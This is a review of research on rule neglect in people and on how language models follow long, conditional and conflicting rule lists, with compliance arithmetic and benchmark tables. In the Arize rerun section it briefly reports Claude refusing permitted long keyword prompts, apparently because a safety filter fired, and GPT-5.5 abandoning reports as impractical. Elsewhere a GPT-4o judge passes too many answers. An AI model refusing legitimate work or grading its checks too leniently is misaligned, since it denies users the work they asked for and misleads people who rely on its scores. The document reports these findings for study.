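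Biondo also found that people with lower fluid intelligence made their errors later in the faces task (r = −.46). The correlation in the letter-monitoring task was similar but not significant. Later errors can still fit the idea that low fluid intelligence mainly makes it hard to form a task model at the start, because someone who fails from beginning to end will have later errors, on average, than someone who recovers quickly.

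People can recite a rule they have just neglected. Biondo suggests this is because a task model has two versions. The full version is dormant in long-term memory, and a smaller active version guides behaviour. A clear cue helps to move a rule from the dormant version to the active one. The experimenter's question "what do you do when you see this symbol?" would be a much better cue than a slash that appears briefly between photographs. If this is right, people questioned during the task, under the same pressure, should often fail to recall the rules they are neglecting. Biondo did not test this prediction.

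### Brain activity when a rule is needed

Brain recordings provide some evidence on whether a neglected rule is missing from memory or remembered but not used. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) taught people either four or ten pairings of words with finger movements, such as flexing the middle finger for "butter". They then tested people on only four of the words, however many they had learned. People made more errors after learning ten pairings. The difference shrank with practice but was still there the fourth time each word appeared.

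If the longer list had weakened people's memory of each pairing, the brain activity specific to that pairing should have been weaker too. Ruge and colleagues checked whether patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex were more alike for two appearances of the same word than for two different words. The patterns were slightly more distinct after ten pairings than after four, but the difference was not significant (p = .07). This fits the idea that people remember the rule but fail to use it, though the evidence is limited because it rests on not finding a difference. Each block also went straight from the instructions to the responses, so some of the extra errors could be ordinary forgetting.

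*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* compared two memorised rules with four and found a difference when people had to use a rule. A symbol told them which picture to watch for over the next 29 seconds. With four rules in memory, a network of frontal and parietal brain areas responded more weakly to the target picture and to pictures belonging to other rules, but not to the symbol or to irrelevant pictures. The weaker response and the extra misses with four rules occurred mainly in the half of the participants with lower fluid intelligence. People made errors on only 1 to 4% of trials, so the decline was small and they were still doing the task well.

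In *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence*, Tschentscher and Sauseng (2022) repeated the experiment with 40 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Everyone recalled all the rules before and after each run. People again missed more with four rules than with two, especially those with lower fluid intelligence scores. Fluid intelligence also predicted the response in the left parietal cortex 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Tschentscher and Sauseng interpret this response as an early stage of focusing on what matters for the current rule. The results of both studies fit a failure to retrieve rules during the task better than a failure to learn them at instruction, though neither study shows that the weaker brain response caused the errors.

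### The same rules with other words

The 2016 experiment by Iveson and colleagues shows another weakness of counting rules. Everyone had the same number of rules, but invented words led to more neglect than ordinary ones. The 95% interval for the difference in mean side error was 0.14 to 0.33. They suggest that new pairings of shapes and words use the same limited working memory as the rules.

They also checked whether saying an unfamiliar word just before the sign distracted people from it. Neglect was almost the same whether or not the pair before the sign required a response (0.30 and 0.31), so this distraction does not explain the neglect.

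Carroll and Bright (2016), in *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, kept the content of the rules the same and changed only how they were divided. They showed 100 adults pairs of coloured shapes and asked them to press a key if the shapes matched in only colour or only form, and to do nothing if they matched in both or neither. Half the participants learned this as two rules, one for when to respond and one for when not to, and the other half learned it as four rules, one for each kind of pair.

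The two groups performed about equally well. They wrongly responded to 40% and 43% of the pairs that matched in both, and failed 50% and 49% of the trials in some way. But failures were significantly more closely related to fluid intelligence in the four-rule group (r = .65) than in the two-rule group (r = .30). Carroll and Bright conclude that fluid intelligence helps people understand a task efficiently as well as carry it out. They think able people can condense a clumsy set of instructions into a better one. Of the 50 people who had learned four rules, 19 did reorganise them, stating them in a different number of parts at the end. But those who condensed the rules did not have significantly higher intelligence scores, so the direct evidence for this explanation is weak.

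This conflicts with Bhandari and Duncan's finding that the format of instructions made no difference. Their account would also suggest that four narrow rules, each tied to one kind of pair, should be easier to use than two broad ones. Carroll and Bright suggest, but did not test, that the wording matters when each rule goes with a distinct event, as in their task, and less when one event requires several decisions.

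Some of the errors in their experiment were also unlike classic neglect. About 80% of participants correctly held back on a pair that matched in both ways and then pressed the key for a later one. In an earlier experiment with the same task, people typically reacted aloud as soon as they pressed the key by mistake. They seem to have had the rule in mind but failed to stop in time, which suggests that an error count can include both failures of impulse control and failures to use a rule.

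### Counting rules by group

Counting all the rules in a task would miss most of what Bhandari and Duncan found. Suppose the vehicles and books sub-tasks each have two rules in their simple form and four in their complex form. A task with one simple and one complex sub-task then has six rules, whichever sub-task is the complex one, so the total doesn't predict that people will mostly fail in the complex sub-task. The total is better at predicting failures overall, because a task with two complex sub-tasks has eight rules and gives people two places to go wrong.

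Counting the rules for each kind of case would be a better measure for this kind of task. Suppose one refund agent has ten extra rules about mattresses and another has one extra rule for each of ten products, for a total of fifteen rules each. If agents behaved like Bhandari and Duncan's participants, the first would have most of its trouble with mattresses, while the second would have little extra trouble with any product.

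This measure differs from running load. If only one of the ten mattress rules applies to a customer's return, the other nine still belong to the same group and could interfere, as the picture rules seem to have done on trials with only one picture.

Deciding what the groups are is harder. The pictures of vehicles and books made the division obvious, and no rule applied to both. Real specifications contain rules such as "end with the case number", which apply to every case and would have to count in every group. Headings in an instruction file may be a poor guide to the groups, because the order of the instructions made so little difference to people. The total number of rules is still worth recording, because the adding rule did harm even though it should have formed its own group.

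## Language models given from ten to five hundred rules at once

Bhandari and Duncan's results suggest that the number of rules is a crude measure of setup complexity. But that number is easy to vary, and many experiments on language models vary little else. The experimenter puts a list of rules in the prompt, asks for one piece of writing or code, and checks which rules the model followed. Compliance nearly always falls as the list grows, but some of that drop would happen even if the rules had no effect on one another.

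### The arithmetic of keeping every rule

Suppose a model keeps each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* rules, it keeps all of them with probability *pⁿ*. A model that keeps each rule 99% of the time will keep all its rules in 90% of its answers when given 10 rules, but in only 45% when given 80. At 95% per rule, it will keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. To keep all 80 in 90% of its answers, a model can break each rule only about once in 760 answers.

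No rule has become harder to keep in this example, so only a fall in per-rule compliance can point to interference.

Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If a model breaks every rule in 5% of its answers and none in the rest, its per-rule compliance and whole-specification compliance are both 95%, however long the list. The opposite happens when a model breaks some rules more often than others. A model that never breaks nine of its ten rules but breaks the tenth half the time also averages 95% per rule, but 50% of its answers will be perfect, compared with the 60% the formula predicts.

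### Up to ten rules on the same task

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, report both measures, which lets us separate the arithmetic from interference. They gave ten models 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post on how to sleep well, with one to ten rules about things like the number of bullet points or the use of commas. They also gave them 500 short Python problems with one to six coding-style rules. The tasks stayed the same as the number of rules rose, a program checked every rule, and they left out combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy.

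The fourth column below, calculated from the formula, gives the expected percentage of perfect answers if per-rule compliance had stayed the same as with a single rule.

| Model and task | Per-rule compliance with one rule | Per-rule compliance with the most rules | Perfect answers expected from arithmetic alone | Perfect answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing, 10 rules | 94 | 85 | 54 | 21 |
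| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing, 10 rules | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 2B, writing, 10 rules | 80 | 55 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, code, 6 rules | 93 | 94 | 65 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, code, 6 rules | 96 | 80 | 78 | 1 |

GPT-4o's results on code show no sign that adding rules made each one harder to follow. It kept each rule as often with six rules as with one, and its perfect answers fell from 93% to 68% because there were more rules to break. On the writing tasks, its perfect answers fell from 94% to 21%. The larger number of rules would have caused 40 points of that drop even if per-rule compliance had held steady, and the other 33 come from lower per-rule compliance. The small model Gemma 2 2B had a much larger drop in per-rule compliance, so the effect of a longer list depends on the model.

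Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on code don't fit the formula. An average of 80% across six rules should produce about 26% perfect answers, but only 1% were perfect, because almost all of the decline was on one rule, which limited every line to 79 characters. Claude followed this rule 97% of the time when it was the only one, and 2% of the time when it was given with the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20% on the same rule.

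Claude's decline may have come mainly from one pair of rules that it couldn't follow together, which was more likely to be present when there were more rules, rather than from the number of rules itself. If Claude always failed when given one particular pair of the six rules, and every combination of rules were equally common, the share of prompts without that pair would be 93%, 80%, 60%, 33% and 0% with two, three, four, five and six rules. Claude's perfect answers were 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%, so one such pair and a few ordinary mistakes would produce nearly the whole decline. The most likely pair is the line-length rule and the rule that the file must include the MIT License notice, since a model that copies the licence without breaking up its long paragraphs will exceed the line limit. This explanation is untested.

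### Predicting failures from the count

Harada and colleagues also tried to predict how often a model would keep every rule. Their simplest successful method was a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a yes-or-no outcome. If *P* is the probability that an answer keeps all the rules, the model is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bn*

where *n* is the number of rules and the data determine *a* and *b*. The regression contains no information about what the rules require. Harada and colleagues tested it on tasks that had not been used to fit it, and at one chosen list length they also made sure that the combinations of rules were new. They put the error at about 10 percentage points. The average errors they list for particular counts are smaller, from 2 to 6 points.

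Their comparison with simpler methods is more informative about interference between rules. One method measured how often a model kept each rule on its own and multiplied those rates together. For ten rules in the writing tasks, its average error was 34 points. Another method multiplied the rates measured with all ten rules present, and its average error was 2 points. So failures were close to independent within a given list, but the rate at which the model kept each rule changed with the length of the list. A developer who tests rules one at a time and multiplies the results will usually overestimate how often the model keeps all of them.

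The regression was less reliable for lists longer than any it had been fitted to. When Harada and colleagues fitted it to data on up to five writing rules, its predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 15 percentage points. The average error fell to 9 points with data on up to seven rules and 3 points with up to nine. An error of 15 points is large, given that the models' actual success rates ranged from zero to about 50%. Predictions for six coding rules, based on data for up to three, were off by 14 points on average and correlated only weakly with the actual results (r = .28).

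The regression predicts only the share of perfect answers over many prompts, for a model already tested on rules of the same kind. It would do this well even if the rules did not interfere with each other, because each added rule is another chance to fail. It does not predict which rule a model will break. If one pair of coding rules does cause most of Claude's failures, then the 48% success rate for four rules is an average of some prompts that nearly always work and others that almost never do. A developer with one particular four-rule prompt would learn little from that average.

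### Scores from judge models

Many studies of instruction-following use a *judge model*, a second language model that checks whether each answer follows the rules. Judge models can assess rules that a program can't check, such as "be polite". Harada and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o works as a judge on rules that a program can check.

| Rules in the prompt | Perfect answers according to the program | Perfect answers according to the judge |
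|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge passed too many answers with both five and ten rules, and its error was larger with ten. A researcher relying on it would report a drop of 16 points between five rules and ten, when the real drop was 36. The judge also has to apply every rule, and it seems to miss more violations as the list grows. A judge with this bias can hide much of the difference between simple and complex specifications.

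### From 10 to 160 rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models on longer lists. Five models each wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Eliav also varied the list's format (markdown, plain text, prose or a table) and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. He ran each combination 20 times, so every percentage below is based on 160 essays.

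If every rule is equally hard and failures are independent, the share of perfect answers should equal the 10-rule share raised to the fourth power at 40 rules and to the eighth power at 80 rules. The "expected" columns show these values.

| Model | 10 rules, observed | 40 rules, expected | 40 rules, observed | 80 rules, expected | 80 rules, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 77 | 23.8 | 60 | 0 |
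| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 71 | 31.2 | 51 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 52 | 11.9 | 27 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 28 | 10.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 12 | 9.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

By 80 rules, all five models had almost stopped giving perfect answers. Arithmetic predicts roughly this result for Qwen 27B, but the three strongest models did far worse than predicted. Sonnet 5's predicted rate of perfect essays with 80 rules was 60%, but it never wrote one.

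Even so, per-rule compliance may have fallen only slightly. Under the formula, Sonnet 5's score at 10 rules corresponds to following each rule 99.4% of the time, and its score at 40 rules corresponds to 96.5%. That drop of about three percentage points per rule is enough to take the model from nearly always succeeding to usually failing.

The mix of rules changed as the lists grew. The five permanent rules, which are harder than the rules about single words, made up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest. The average rule therefore got easier, so the expected figures are probably too low and the true shortfall is larger than it looks. Eliav adds in a footnote, without giving figures, that the floor at 80 rules also appears when he scores only the five permanent rules. This is the most useful result in the experiment because the number of rules he scored stayed at five, so having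 more rules to score can't explain the drop.

The result could still reflect a harder essay, because the word-count range stayed in force while the number of required words grew. The model had to fit more of these words into a short text with a fixed number of paragraphs.

The format of the list mattered much less than its length. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, and the only model with a consistent difference between the two, Qwen 35B, did up to 4.8 points better with plain text. The exception was Gemini Flash, whose per-rule compliance at 40 rules was 18 points lower with prose than with plain text. Many of the failed answers Eliav read contained no essay, only what appeared to be the end of the model's private check of the rules. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance at 160 rules by 5 to 7 points for Haiku and Qwen 35B, lowered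 it by almost 9 points for Gemini Flash and about 2 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

### Five hundred keywords in one report

The longest lists come from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. The model has to write a business report, and each rule requires it to include one exact business term. They took the terms from American companies' annual filings and gave 20 models between 10 and 500 of them, in steps of ten, with five runs at each step. A program searched each report for the terms. The score is the share of rules followed, so the formula for perfect answers cannot explain a drop in it.

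Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at 500 rules, followed 68.9% of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the number of rules increases. In *threshold decay*, compliance is almost perfect up to some point and then drops. In *linear decay*, it falls at a steady rate. In *exponential decay*, it falls steeply at first and then levels off at a low score.

| Model | Shape | 50 rules | 100 rules | 250 rules | 500 rules |
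|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | Threshold | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout each included a roughly fixed number of keywords, so their percentages fell steeply as the list grew from 50 to 500. Haiku included about 39 of 50 keywords, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500, while Llama 4 Scout included between 23 and 34 at each of these lengths. Haiku also took about 11 seconds whether it had 50 rules or 500, which suggests that it wrote a report of about the same length each time and that this length limited how many keywords it could fit. A limit on how many rules it could handle would produce the same pattern,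 and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

Output length also affected the strongest models. At 500 rules, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so Jaroslawicz and colleagues estimate that at least one word in three would have had to be a keyword. Reports from o3 and the related model o4-mini became noticeably less coherent, while those from most other models stayed readable. The researchers reran a prompt if the model refused, just listed the keywords or wrote something that a judge model rated incoherent, so IFScale scores describe the reports that passed this filter. Kutomanov points out that the task is hard only because the reports must be coherent, since any model could copy out a list of words.

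#### Errors by position in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also tested whether models neglect rules near the end of the list. They divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third, so a value above 1 means that models made more errors on later rules. The ratio was usually highest at around 150 to 200 rules and then fell toward 1. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 3.4 at 100 rules, 2.9 at 250 and 1.6 at 500. The researchers interpret this fall as a change from neglecting mainly the later rules to failing throughout the list.

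For the weakest models, the ratio falls partly because they break so many rules that it can't be high. Claude 3.5 Haiku broke 91.5% of the rules at 500. Even if it had broken every rule in the last two thirds of the list, it would still have broken about three quarters of those in the first third, so its ratio, which was 1.17, could not have exceeded 1.34. The ratio is also unstable when a model breaks very few rules, as with o3, which missed only about two words out of 100. Models between these extremes provide stronger evidence, but they don't all follow the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was slightly higher at 500 rules than at 250.

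Most of the errors were omissions, where the model left out a required word altogether. Occasionally a model altered the word instead, writing "accountable" when it should have written "accountability". At 500 rules, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every altered word.

#### Newer models on the same test

These limits went out of date within a year. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models scored about as they had before, but newer ones included all 500 keywords, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 followed 99% of the rules at almost every number tested up to 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well up to 5,000 rules, while Claude Opus 4.7 had fallen to about half by that number. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to omit keywords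 at around 750 rules and was missing nearly half by 2,000.

Some failures at these lengths had causes other than forgetting rules. Claude refused many prompts, apparently because long lists of random words sometimes triggered a safety filter. Gemini sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report containing thousands of prescribed words was not practical. Arize ran GPT-5.5 only 92 times in total, so its exact limit is uncertain, but its improvement over the 2025 models is far too large to be noise.

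A threshold measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next model's threshold. The 2025 estimate that models start to struggle at 150 rules was far off for GPT-5.5, at least for keywords.

### The same model with seven harder rules

GPT-5.5 does much worse when the rules are less uniform. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with between one and twelve rules drawn from 36 kinds. Some rules applied to single words or letters, and others to the structure of the text, such as making each sentence longer than the one before. GPT-5.5 did best but followed only 79.8% of the rules overall, and with seven rules, fewer than half of its answers followed every rule. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

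A model can handle thousands of rules of one kind and struggle with seven of another, so the number of rules means little without a description of what they require. Vasileva found that, with each added rule, compliance with rules about structure fell about twice as much, relative to its initial level, as compliance with rules about words. Compliance fell most for rules that a model has to track throughout the answer and least for rules that it can satisfy with a single decision.

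Averaged over all the models, per-rule compliance with *k* rules closely followed 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), so each added rule lowered compliance by about 8% of its previous level. At eight rules, compliance was 41%. Vasileva drew rules of similar difficulty for every number of rules and shuffled their order, so harder rules or worse positions are unlikely to explain the fall. The loss per added rule varied widely between models and was about 2% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

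Vasileva attributes the collapse in perfect answers to accumulation rather than interference, using "interference" to mean clashes between particular pairs of rules. She checked 601 pairs and found that breaking one rule was only weakly related to breaking the other (an average correlation of .07). Where failures did coincide, the rules usually depended on the same feature, as when a wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentences. These results show how often failures occur together, so they are compatible with each rule becoming harder to keep when other rules are present, as the fall from 72% to 41% indicates.

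The formula only makes sense for one model at a time, so applying it to her averages is misleading. At eight rules, 41% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, yet 5.7% of answers were perfect. Much of the gap must come from averaging over very unequal models, because a few strong ones produce most of the perfect answers.

### Lists that no answer can satisfy

Some experiments include rules that contradict each other, which makes the fall in compliance look worse than it is. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew up to 20 rules at random from a set of 22. They left in combinations that were impossible to follow because developers don't always remove them. All three models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

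Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 contain rules that can't both be followed. For example, one rule requires at most 50 words and another at least 150, and an answer in the data format JSON can't also have the headings that several other rules require. When a list contains 20 of the 22 rules, each pair has an 82% chance of appearing, so the average list contained about twelve impossible pairs. No model could therefore have come close to 100%. The three models can still be compared because they were given the same kind of list, but the size of the decline depends on the rules as well as the models.

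Anand and Chattaraj also found pairs of rules that a model could have followed together but usually didn't. They estimate that these make up about 12% of the possible pairs, although their 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't quite contain that figure. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) likewise conclude in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between rules grows with the number of rules and is an important reason compliance falls. In experiments like these, the number of rules is partly a proxy for the number of conflicts between them.

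### Every rule applies to every answer

The evidence is strong that models follow a smaller share of their rules as the number of rules grows. The decline appears with keyword, layout and coding-style rules, in weak models and most strong ones, and when programs do the scoring. It probably also occurs outside artificial lists, since *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from instructions for agents, reports that performance generally declines as the number of constraints rises.

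Nearly every rule these experiments add also gives the model more to do in its answer, so the complexity of the setup and the amount of work rise together. A model given 500 keywords has to fit 450 more words into its report than a model given 50. Removing contradictory rules doesn't separate the two, and neither does checking that the rules are equally hard on their own.

The refund agent has fifteen rules, but only five concern the kettle, and these results could mean that it will behave like a model with fifteen rules or like one with five. The closest equivalent to a mattress rule in these experiments is Eliav's ban on a word that the essay would not have contained anyway. The model can keep that rule by doing nothing, so if adding such rules made it miss the required closing sentence, the extra work of following more rules would be a much less likely explanation. However, Eliav mixed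 these rules with ones that required words, and did not report their effect separately.

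## Conditional, dependent and conflicting rules

Most of the tests with many rules used flat lists, in which no rule changes what another requires. Companies rarely write instructions that way. Their rules have exceptions, depend on the results of earlier steps and sometimes conflict, so two sets of instructions with the same number of rules can differ a lot in difficulty.

### Harder rules for the refund agent

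Some conditions are easy to notice. If the refund agent must ask a supervisor about refunds over 100 euros, it will see the price when it looks up the order. The condition in "pass the case to a person if the customer mentions an injury" is easier to miss. The customer with the kettle might write "the lid caught me a bit" in her third message, and the agent would get no other signal that the rule now applies.

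Rules can also form a chain, in which the result of one rule feeds the next. Suppose the agent has to decide whether the kettle is faulty, use that decision to set the refund, and use the refund amount to decide whether a supervisor must approve it. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time when the earlier steps were right, it gets all three right 86% of the time. Three separate rules, each kept 95% of the time, would also all be kept 86% of the time. But average compliance per rule would be 95% for the separate rules and only 90% for the chain, assuming that a mistake spoils every later step. A chain can therefore look like interference even when no single step has become harder.

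When a rule has nested exceptions, each one can reverse the answer. For example, a company might tell its agent to "refuse returns after thirty days, unless the item is faulty, but refuse those too if the customer caused the fault". A customer returns a cracked kettle after forty days and admits that she dropped it. The agent should refuse because of the thirty-day limit, accept because of the fault, and finally refuse because she caused it. An agent that misses the last exception would accept the return, which is the opposite of what the company wants.

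Finally, two rules may conflict. An agent can follow both "always tell customers why a payment is late" and "never reveal that a payment is under fraud review" with almost every customer. The rules conflict only when a customer asks about a payment that is late because of a fraud review, so a developer could test the agent for weeks without seeing the problem.

### Simple measures of structure

A developer can calculate several measures from the text of a specification, but each leaves out something important.

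| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules with a trigger | Conditional rules divided by all rules | How hard each condition is to notice and how often it holds |
| Depth of conditions | The most conditions the agent must check to know what one rule requires | How many rules are that deep, and whether real cases get that far |
| Possible pairs | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* rules | Whether any of the pairs interact |
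| Actual links | Pairs in which one rule changes, precedes or blocks the other | Clashes among three or more rules, and links that nobody has spotted |

Ten rules form 45 possible pairs and forty rules form 780, whether or not the rules interact. The number of pairs therefore can't explain why one ten-rule specification is harder to follow than another.

Counting the actual links between rules is more informative but takes more work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a way to turn laws and company policies into a graph, where each point is a rule and each line shows that one rule implies another, contradicts it, or must come before it. Dividing the number of lines by the number of possible pairs would give a density that can be compared across specifications of different sizes. An AI model draws the lines, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the model spots the links.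 The location of the links may also matter, because in Bhandari and Duncan's experiments on people, rules interfered mainly with other rules in the same sub-task.

All four measures describe the specification, but the difficulty of a conditional rule also depends on the case. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) gives an example from a test with a ten-rule policy, where lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. Every measure in the table is the same for both stakes. An agent that slightly misremembers the threshold will probably handle a 60% stake correctly but fail at 24%.

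### ComplexBench and its branches

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, an early attempt to test these structures separately. It contains 1,150 instructions, each asking for a single written answer, and has four basic types of instruction. "Single" has one rule, and "And" has several that all apply at once. "Chain" has several tasks that the model must do in order, each with its own rules. "Selection" has branches, and the model must follow the one that a condition picks out. An instruction can also nest these types inside one another.

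The scores below are the percentages of yes-or-no questions about the answers that each model passed.

| Structure | Average number of rules | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 4.1 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| Chain, one level | 4.9 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Selection, one level | 2.1 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Selection, two levels | 3.1 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| Selection, three or more levels | 3.8 | 69.4 | 59.2 | 67.5 |
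| Selection with Chain, three or more levels | 5.3 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.1 |

The number of rules would be a poor predictor here. All three models did worse on one-level Selection prompts than on And prompts, even though the Selection prompts have half as many rules. Prompt length could instead explain the difference, since And prompts average 279 characters, compared with 753 for one-level Selection prompts and 1,410 for the deepest ones.

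The scoring also widens the gap. If an answer follows the wrong branch, Wen and colleagues mark every question about the right branch as failed. One-level Selection prompts average 2.9 questions. Suppose one asks about the choice of branch and the other 1.9 depend on it. If GPT-4 chose the right branch 88% of the time and then passed 88% of the remaining questions, as it did with And prompts, its score would be 0.88 × (1 + 1.9 × 0.88) / 2.9, or 81%. That is almost exactly its actual score, so its lower score on simple branches may come entirely from choosing the wrong one. Chains are scored in a similar way, with a failure in one task counting against all the questions about the next.

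Wen and colleagues suspect that models also have trouble carrying out the right branch because the irrelevant ones interfere, as mattress rules might interfere with a kettle return. But the calculation above shows that the one-level scores can be explained without this interference. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the researchers had it choose a branch in one turn and carry it out in the next. Its score on the deepest Selection prompts fell from 47.5% to 41.1%, perhaps because mistakes accumulated from turn to turn.

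They also tested whether models check the condition, by giving them the same branches with different inputs. One instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. A model that always writes in Chinese will pass with the *Mona Lisa* and fail with a painting of a galloping horse. For nested conditions, GPT-4 answered every version in a group fully correctly in only 14.9% of the groups. This is a strict standard, since one failed question in one version fails the whole group. A developer who tests a conditional rule on only one kind of case can't tell whether the agent checked the condition or would have responded the same way regardless.

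### Conditions in real agent prompts

The prompts in *AGENTIF* come from 50 real agents, including commercial ones, and contain 11.9 rules on average. About 43% of the rules in such applications are conditional. QwQ-32B followed every rule in only 27.2% of its answers, the highest rate of any model tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between types of rule is more useful now than the scores.

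All 15 models followed conditional rules less often than plain ones, by 13 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of plain rules and 35.1% of conditional ones. Because both kinds of rule come from the same collection of prompts, the gap is unlikely to come from longer prompts or longer lists. The scoring leaves out rules whose conditions did not hold, which keeps them from inflating the results but also means that models aren't penalized for applying a rule when they shouldn't.

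Conditional rules might also require harder things than plain rules do. To check this, the researchers took the conditional rules that four models had broken and told the models to follow them unconditionally. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that in those cases the model had misjudged whether the condition held. In the remaining cases, the model broke the rule even without the condition.

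That 30% could explain most of the gap between conditional and plain rules. If GPT-4o had followed 30% of the conditional rules it broke, its score would have risen from 35.1% to about 55%, close to its 58.0% on plain rules. The true effect could be smaller, since any change in wording might have led the models to follow some of the rules they had broken. The researchers also retested only failures, and removing the conditions from rules the models had followed might have caused some new mistakes.

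About a quarter of the instructions contain rules about other rules, which *AGENTIF* calls meta constraints. Some add detail to another rule, some set priorities, and some tell the model to follow only one of several rules. Models generally did worst on this last type. The researchers suggest that such a rule may seem to conflict with the rules it sets aside.

### Rules about using tools

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 tasks that require tools. It divides the rules into twelve kinds, such as a limit on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls or a required format for the final answer. The average task has rules of seven kinds. A program checks the agent after each step, tells it about any violation and lets it try again. The scores below are the percentage of tasks that an agent solved without breaking any rule along the way, when the model reasons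 before answering. The last row averages the published scores of all nine models.

| Model | One lookup | Several separate lookups | A chain of lookups | Several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.0 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| Average of nine models | 13 | 12 | 17 | 6 |

On average, the models did slightly better on tasks with a chain of lookups than on tasks with a single lookup, so dependence alone did not make these tasks harder. Scores dropped only when a task had several chains. Each column covers only 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

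Tasks with several chains also have more rules. Ye and colleagues gave each suitable kind of rule a 50% chance of inclusion, and more kinds suit a task with several chains. For instance, a rule about the order of calls makes no sense for a single lookup. Tasks with one lookup should therefore have about 6 kinds of rule, and tasks with several chains about 7.5. Because structural complexity, difficulty and the number of rules all increase together, the scores can't be used to separate their effects.

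Models most often broke requirements for the final answer and limits on resources, especially the total number of tool calls, so the results for each kind of rule don't show that dependent rules are the hardest either. Ye and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, which would make them careless about resource limits. CCTU doesn't test how agents handle conflicting rules because the researchers removed them.

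### Agents under company policies

Company policies combine all of these structures. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in five settings, including a bank and a library, using a test now called SOPBench. Each request involves one main action, such as a transfer, and the policy lists what the agent must check before taking it. The agent may have to check one thing, all of several things, any one of several, or several in order. The checks can have requirements of their own. On average, an action had 2.65 conditions.

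Every model with results in this comparison except GPT-4o passed fewer tasks when the requested action had more conditions. This is mostly an effect of running load, since all of those conditions applied to the task. Li and colleagues also compared the full policy with a short version that contained only the tools and rules relevant to the request. Every model except GPT-4o did significantly worse with the full version. This test resembles the fifteen-rule refund agent, but the full version added irrelevant tools as well as irrelevant rules, and either could have caused the drop.

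The τ-bench family of tests adds a simulated customer, played by another model. In τ²-bench, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes it, the agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. It must refuse some requests and carry out others correctly, and its success depends largely on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. A newer version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), spreads a bank's rules over about 700 interconnected documents. The best agents completed about 25.5% of the tasks.

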